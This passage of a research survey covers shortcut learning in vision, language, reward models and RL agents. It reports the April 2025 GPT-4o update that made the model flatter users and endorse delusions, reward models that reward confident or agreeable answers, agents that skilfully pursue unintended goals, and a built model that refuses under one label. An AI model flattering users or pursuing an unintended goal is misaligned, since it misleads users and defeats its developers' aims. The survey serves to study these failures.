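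Vision-language models can also use facts learned from text as a shortcut, such as the fact that dogs have four legs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests for this with pictures of 91 kinds of animal with an extra leg. *CounterCount* (2026) applies the same idea to other parts, such as ears and wheels, to find out when a model reports the usual number instead of the one in the image.

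In the extreme case, a model can do well on an image benchmark without seeing the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other leading models on six visual benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described the missing pictures in detail. The study also reports results for a small text-only model trained on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

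The text-only result is the stronger of the two because it shows that the wording of the questions and answers contained enough information for a high score. The 70% to 80% figure is harder to interpret because it includes answers that would be right by chance, and because a model that can guess without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. Even so, a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

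### When context is good evidence

People use context too. Someone who sees a blurred brown shape in a meadow is right to think of a cow before a seal. Radiologists also know things about a patient that are not in the X-ray, and Zech and colleagues list the lack of this information as a limitation of their study.

Probability theory supports taking the hospital into account. The odds of a disease after seeing an X-ray are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. With the Mount Sinai rate of 34.2%, the odds beforehand are 0.52, and the shadow raises them to 5.2, a probability of 84%. With the NIH rate of 1.2%, the same shadow gives a probability of only 11%. A model that ignored the hospital would get the probability wrong for both groups of patients.

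Removing context can reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues further trained a vision-language model on pictures with misleading features, its accuracy on kinds of correlation absent from that training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, so the associations had been helping it answer them.

Using context is a fault when the context no longer predicts the answer in the places where people use the system. A metal token that identifies Mount Sinai cannot show how common pneumonia is in Indiana. Even for the original two institutions, the link between hospital and pneumonia was partly artificial, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted as cases reports in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Hospital staff can correct a rate of disease more easily if the hospital supplies it as a separate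 number than if the network infers it from a token.

Context should also not outweigh clear evidence about the object itself. An umbrella is a reasonable sign of rain if the sky is out of view, but not if the picture shows bright sunshine. A beach should lower a system's confidence that a distant shape is a cow, but it should hardly matter when the whole animal is clearly visible.

Some features appear in an image only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, such as ink around a mole. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A network that detects the condition by recognising the drain will identify many patients who are already being treated, but it may miss untreated patients, who need treatment most. Testing the network at another hospital would not necessarily reveal the problem, because doctors there use drains too.

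In an earlier study of the NIH images, a network had an AUC of 0.940 for patients with drains and 0.770 for those without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in a classifier built on MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. The gap shrank mainly because the newer classifier did worse on patients with drains, while it did only slightly better on those without. The comparison is rough because software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers inspected five of these images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain".

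## Unintended features in language models

Researchers can learn which features a text model uses by deleting or rewriting part of its input. Many of the clearest early results came from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

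### Answers from half of the question

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, so the task requires both sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the test pairs in SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

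The clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts, came from the way people had written the data. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they probably fell into habits that saved time. To contradict a premise, they often used words such as "nobody", "no" or "never". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a detail that the premise neither confirmed nor excluded, such as a reason. For an entailed one, they replaced a specific word with a general one or cut words out. Length therefore became a clue too. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed.

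SNLI's instructions to crowd workers may have caused some of these unintended features. They gave the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one. Across the dataset, the words "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and phrases stating a purpose are associated with neutral pairs.

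Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that take both sentences as input. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. This gap suggests that the model relied on artefacts, although some pairs in the second group may be harder for other reasons. The model must also have used the premise to some extent, or it would have done much worse on that group.

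Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. If developers remove every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Replacing crowd workers with language models does not prevent artefacts either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind in pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

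### Sentences that share the same words

Some shortcuts need both sentences. One is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It wrongly gives the same answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can handle those examples with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. That leaves 128 examples that clearly favour a model that uses grammar.

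The researchers built a stress test called HANS to find out whether models had learned the rule. They filled in sentence templates to make 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The rule gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. The researchers then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that was among the best at the time.

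All four models had scored well on the ordinary test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the rule worked, but when it failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

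BERT could probably tell these sentences apart. Earlier research had found that it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing a subject from an object. The original training data had too few examples that required grammar, and the models made fewer of these mistakes when McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS.

### A hundred versions of BERT

That 0% came from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, therefore trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, always starting from the same pretrained weights. As in the seed comparisons by D'Amour and colleagues, only arbitrary choices changed: the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. These are the lowest and highest scores among the 100 models:

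| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs with the same words in a different arrangement, where the overlap rule fails | 5% | 55% |
| Those in which only the subject and object are swapped | 0% | 66% |

On the ordinary test, pairs of these models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average, so a developer comparing them on that test would have seen little difference. Results on the other main parts of HANS were also fairly consistent, so the seed mattered much more for some kinds of sentence than for others.

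The models with high and low scores on these pairs seem to be separate types. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, in which those using grammar and those relying on shared words occupied different basins of the loss. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low loss, separated from other basins by settings with higher loss. This separation may help explain why training does not turn a model of one type into the other once it has settled.

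D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each 20 times on MultiNLI. Accuracy on the ordinary test again stayed within about one percentage point, while HANS scores varied widely and depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated, so a model that avoided one shortcut could still depend on another.

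### Gender and occupation

An unintended feature can also be a social stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues trained their five pretrained models to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, again 20 times each. The 100 resulting models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human judgements.

The researchers then gave each model sentences that differed only in who was walking, and calculated

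similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

The result should be about zero if the model does not associate doctors with either gender. Across many occupations, the correlation between the results and the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others.

More accurate models did not reliably have stronger gender associations. The rank correlation between the two was 0.21 (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.40). Results were similar on a task in which models decide whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so changing the random seed affected this correlation about as much as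 changing the design.

All of these correlations are positive, so every model followed the statistics to some degree, and the seed affected how closely. A correlation does not measure the size of the differences in similarity, so a model could follow the employment figures closely while treating men and women almost alike.

On the pronoun task, models that shared a pretraining seed tended to have similar gender correlations. Developers who start from a downloaded model may inherit part of its bias, and fine-tuning it again with a new seed will produce only some of the possible correlations.

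### Grammar as a sign of the subject

BERT needed separate training for each task, usually on a single labelled dataset. Large language models learn many tasks from far more varied text, so they may depend less on clues specific to one dataset. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models depend on a subtler clue, the grammar of a question.

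A template describes a sentence's grammar as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. If questions with this template usually ask about geography, a model could learn to answer any such question about Paris with "France" and pay little attention to the other words.

To test this, the researchers took 17 types of facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book. They wrote a separate, neutrally worded template for each type, producing sentences such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then trained open OLMo-2 language models on 21,606 such examples.

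After training, they tested five versions of each prompt, first with its own template and then with one from another subject area. In a template from another area, a model had to complete a fact about a country in the grammar it had learned for genres. The examples below illustrate the five versions with an ordinary question, and the numbers are the accuracy of the model with 1 billion parameters:

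| Version of the prompt | Illustration | Own template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Random words with the same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 | 0.44 |

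The model treated a word and its opposite almost the same as long as the grammar stayed the same, but it did much worse when a paraphrase kept the meaning and changed the grammar. Switching to another subject's template also made a difference, which would not have happened if the model had simply memorised that Paris goes with France.

Shaib and colleagues report that a model still answered "France" when they asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This result was not typical, since accuracy with random words was only 0.24, so grammar alone was usually not enough to produce the expected answer. The results for words with opposite meanings are better evidence that the model depended on unintended features, because it still gave the expected answer about nine times in ten even though those prompts were also wrong.

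A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, still had the problem. Its accuracy reached 0.84 on paraphrases, but its accuracy on the training wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40 with another subject's template.

The experiment's design encouraged the shortcut because the neutral wording left the template as one of the few clues to which kind of fact the model should give. The results therefore show that language models can learn to depend on grammar in this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

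The researchers also tested existing models with templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions and answers. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

These results are harder to interpret. The researchers did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails with the original wording will often also fail with synonyms. This sorting would therefore produce a gap in any model that is sensitive to wording, whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either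 model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

### How patients word their messages

People writing to a medical chatbot may make typing errors, exaggerate or sound unsure, but none of this should change the advice if the symptoms are the same. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using posts from a medical forum on Reddit and synthetic cancer cases with patient summaries generated by GPT-4. The study changed each post or case in nine ways. Some changes, such as extra spaces, typing errors or capital letters, affected only the form. Others swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more uncertain or more colourful.

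Four models, including GPT-4, answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other medical resource. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so they subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the original message.

Altering the messages changed the models' advice about managing at home in an additional 7.3% of cases on average. A colourful tone changed it in an additional 12.9% of cases, and even extra spaces changed it in an additional 6.4%. Some of these changes were potentially harmful. The models wrongly advised self-care about 4 percentage points more often with the altered messages than when the original message was repeated. Overall accuracy did not change, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the extra errors.

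In a second experiment, the models diagnosed more than 1,300 cases, either from a written description or in a simulated conversation. Every kind of change reduced accuracy, by about 7 points on average.

A language model rewrote the messages to change the tone or gender and also classified the advice in all the answers, so its mistakes may explain some of the measured differences. Unlike extra spaces, a change of tone could be medically relevant, because a doctor might reasonably take a patient's apparent distress into account.

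To examine tone, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten physicians the same kinds of rewritten case. No physician saw two versions of one case. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who had read the original. On the original cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians 90.5%. A colourful tone reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o by 10.1 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by 15.9.

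The researchers then kept only the cases in which the rewriting did not change the physicians' majority recommendation. Averaged over all the gender and tone changes, the physicians' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen, and only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, a medical model. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so accuracy on those cases was a poor guide to which model was least sensitive to wording.

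The errors in the two studies went in different directions. In the first, irrelevant changes made models recommend too little care more often. In the second, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the changes often made this worse. A hospital therefore could not correct the problem by making every model more cautious. The models in the second study are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so its figures may not apply to the newer ones.

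Changing one word can change a language model's diagnosis. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge notes showed that a patient had a particular disease. They chose 16 diseases for which gender should not affect the answer, and swapped the word in the prompt that gave the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension, and was 35.1% for diabetes. Because the notes stayed the same, the prompt may sometimes have contradicted them about the patient's gender, which could have confused this small model.

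None of these experiments traces the errors to particular training examples. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, but that people use the models for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. Exam questions contain few typing errors or dramatic descriptions, so a good exam score does little to constrain how a model responds to such features.

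### What reward models learn from people's choices

The reward models that developers use to train language models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and its own training adjusts the scores to fit those choices under the formula

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

People who compare answers to train a reward model do not have to state why they preferred one. If better answers also tend to be longer or to contain lists, the reward model can learn to score length or lists instead of quality.

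*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list or similar structure, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Even a moderate preference can have a large effect once a language model trains on the reward. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they use a list, and people choose the list 65.5% of the time. The formula fits these choices when the list adds ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 to the score. If a list adds this much to every answer's score, the model scores highest by always using one, even though people preferred the plain answer about a third of the time. Developers normally penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, which limits the effect but doesn't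 remove the incentive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to separate the effects of five features from quality. In each pair, one version was longer, more structured, more agreeable, vaguer or heavier in jargon than the other. They tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges, and asked people to compare 100 pairs for each feature. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons.

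The reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. They disagreed least on structure, about 15% of the time, because people often liked the lists too. A reward model's strong preference for a feature therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model rewarded features that people slightly disliked.

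Agreement with the user is a difficult case because people may reward it themselves. People preferred agreeable answers in about 50% of cases, and the reward models did so about as often, but the language models acting as judges preferred them in roughly 75% to 85%. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A reward model that learns to favor agreement from people's choices has fitted its data correctly, even if its developers wanted it to reward truth.

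These problems persist in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found biases involving length, confidence and agreement. To test for length bias, they took a set of school mathematics problems and wrote a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer to each. The long answers averaged 477 words, the short correct answers 171 and the wrong answers 184. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite fault and more often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

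Fein and colleagues also added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When only the correct answer had this phrase, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one that sounded certain. Training a language model on these scores favours answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right.

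Correcting a language model's dependence on one unintended feature can also make it depend more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that length, confidence and agreement tend to occur together, and that each is some evidence of quality. If developers stop rewarding length, training can make the language model sound more confident or agree more. The paper also cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate overall. They more than doubled its failures on prompts for which people preferred a longer answer.

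### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable to users at the expense of honest or useful advice. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

OpenAI first trained its models on examples of ideal responses, then used reinforcement learning, scoring the models' own responses with a set of reward signals. The signals covered whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal shaped how the finished models behaved.

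The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users can also favour responses that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

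Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally gave good results. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the positive response from users and launched the update.

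The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting this fault because their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update used as a reward. A model that had learned to please users could do well on both the reward and the tests. OpenAI concluded that the tests lacked the right signals.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon found that ChatGPT uncritically praised almost any idea, and according to VentureBeat (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI reported that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

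In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation fits what researchers have found in reward models, but the company did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

If users give more approval to agreeable answers, the thumbs-up signal conflicts with the intended objective rather than just underspecifying it. A model has to flatter people to score highest on that signal, so collecting more of the same feedback would not help, and the other reward signals have to outweigh it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

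## Agents that learn an unintended goal

OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was a flawed reward because users sometimes approve of flattery. An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its reward is always correct. If what its designers want always coincides with something else during training, the agent may learn to pursue the other thing, and may do so skilfully when the two no longer coincide.

### The coin at the end of the level

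In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. They learned to reach the coin reliably. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

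An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so the number of coins an agent collects can hide that it has learned an unintended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent.

"Move right" and "go to the wall" both describe what the agents did. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates, however, were highest just in front of the wall, and adding or removing the coin made no clear difference to them. Getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all fitted the training levels equally well, and neither part of the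 network had learned to depend on the coin.

The network could have learned the intended goal. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often.

In another game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up another key always let them earn more reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

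### Lost skill, wrong reward and wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralisation. The agent gets a low reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new setting. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule d with no goal behind it:

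p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The sums run over all the reward functions and all the rules under consideration. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The researchers could calculate both in a small grid. An agent that walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers judge by watching what the agent does.

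An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has lost its competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties. Following the bad partner gave a large negative score, while acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

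Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if it could do the task after a little further tuning. They treat a goal purely as a description of behaviour, so an agent has the goal of moving right if it does that well, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly written reward. The boat-racing agent that circled around targets scored highly on its training reward, so the fault was in the reward. The CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward when the coin is moved, and a developer who inspected that reward would find nothing to correct.

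The training data may even contain the information that separates the two goals. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent collected apples for a reward and could pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it against monsters. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, so it was usually right to look for shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not do this.

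This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking a question first.

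### Which goal a maze agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a more specific explanation, based on over 1,000 agents trained in a simpler maze. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue grids of numbers. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line. Its apparent preference for yellow may therefore be partly an inability to detect the red line.

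The grid an agent used depended on chance. The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the training levels. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, and most still navigated well. The colour grid explained only part of the agents' choices. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

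In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how well they could predict what an agent would pursue in a new setting. They trained each of 298 maze agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them to reach a second. Some of the training mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then put every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 attempts.

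Nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent with one another. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo formula that ranks chess players:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If one object scores 200 points more than another, an agent should choose it 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices and tested them on the rest. The higher-scoring object was the more popular one in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had mostly never encountered in training.

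Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. Brown and Young summarised the pattern in a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. In this model, training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to their similarity to it, and the similarities are fitted to all the agents together. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond only 29%. But after training on a red diamond, shape and colour matter about equally, and a blue diamond and a red cross each get about 42% of the red diamond's value.

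Agents also kept preferences learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two training goals shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured red more than before, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young connect this to gradient starvation, in which a feature the network already uses slows the learning of others.

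A version of the model that used only the last stage of training predicted much worse than the full one. A version that used both stages but left out their order predicted almost as well as the full model. Overall, then, what an agent trained on mattered more than the order of the stages.

The finding about shape seems to contradict Langosco and colleagues, but neither result is a general law. The two experiments used different networks, and yellow fills two colour grids while Brown and Young's red and blue each fill one. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much an agent would change if retrained, although their many similar training histories partly make up for this.

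### Needless web searches

Language-model agents choose which tools to use, but developers often reward them only for the final answer. An agent that runs a pointless web search and then answers correctly therefore gets the same reward as one that answers correctly without searching. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a reward would teach an agent to use web search for a bad reason.

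They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, for which searching the web helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code helps. In each training run, they attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question. One tag looked like a label from a web index, another was the word "REFERENCE", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. They then gave the agent school mathematics questions with and without the tag:

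| Tag used in training | Search rate with tag | Search rate without | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| "REFERENCE" | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Answer format | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The web-index tag raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the answers would probably have missed the increase. The answer-format tag caused fewer needless searches but reduced accuracy more. Before training, none of the tags had any real effect on searching.

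The association also had to be strong. With the answer-format tag, the effect appeared when at least 80% of the tagged training examples were factual questions and almost vanished at 70%.

When Yang and colleagues instead attached code-related tags to the mathematics problems, the agent did not learn to run much needless code on factual questions. They attribute the difference to the agent having learned to use search well but not Python, which left no successful habit for the tag to trigger. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed flat. The tag also had to suit the tool; code-related tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

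If this is right, an agent may pick up more of these shortcuts as it gets better at using its tools. But the experiment compared only two tools, which differ in many ways besides how well the agent learned them, and each result comes from a single training run.

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by rewarding the decision as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not have answered correctly without it. The reward became

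1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

where the penalty applies in both cases. With the web-index tag, the agent then searched on 0.2% of the mathematics questions whether or not the tag was there, and its accuracy was 92.8% with the tag and 88.8% without. Searching is never useful on such questions, so these figures do not establish whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches.

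An agent can also pick up a misleading pattern after training, from its stored experience. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested systems that let language-model agents save and retrieve past episodes. Memory improved performance on ordinary tasks but made agents more likely to act on spurious patterns in what they retrieved. An agent doing household tasks might go to the microwave just because a retrieved episode mentioned one.

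### Better on one label, useless on another

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that rewarding correct answers in one setting can destroy performance in another. They built a model specifically to demonstrate this failure, so the result proves that it is possible but not that it happens in ordinary training.

The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters equally often on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared once with the label A and once with the label B. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

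They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name used. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A but fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B, although the questions were identical. The model still had its knowledge of science, but answering as Alice earned more reward under label A, so training made it answer as Alice everywhere, and Alice refuses under label B. Training on label B alone had the reverse effect. The same pattern appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

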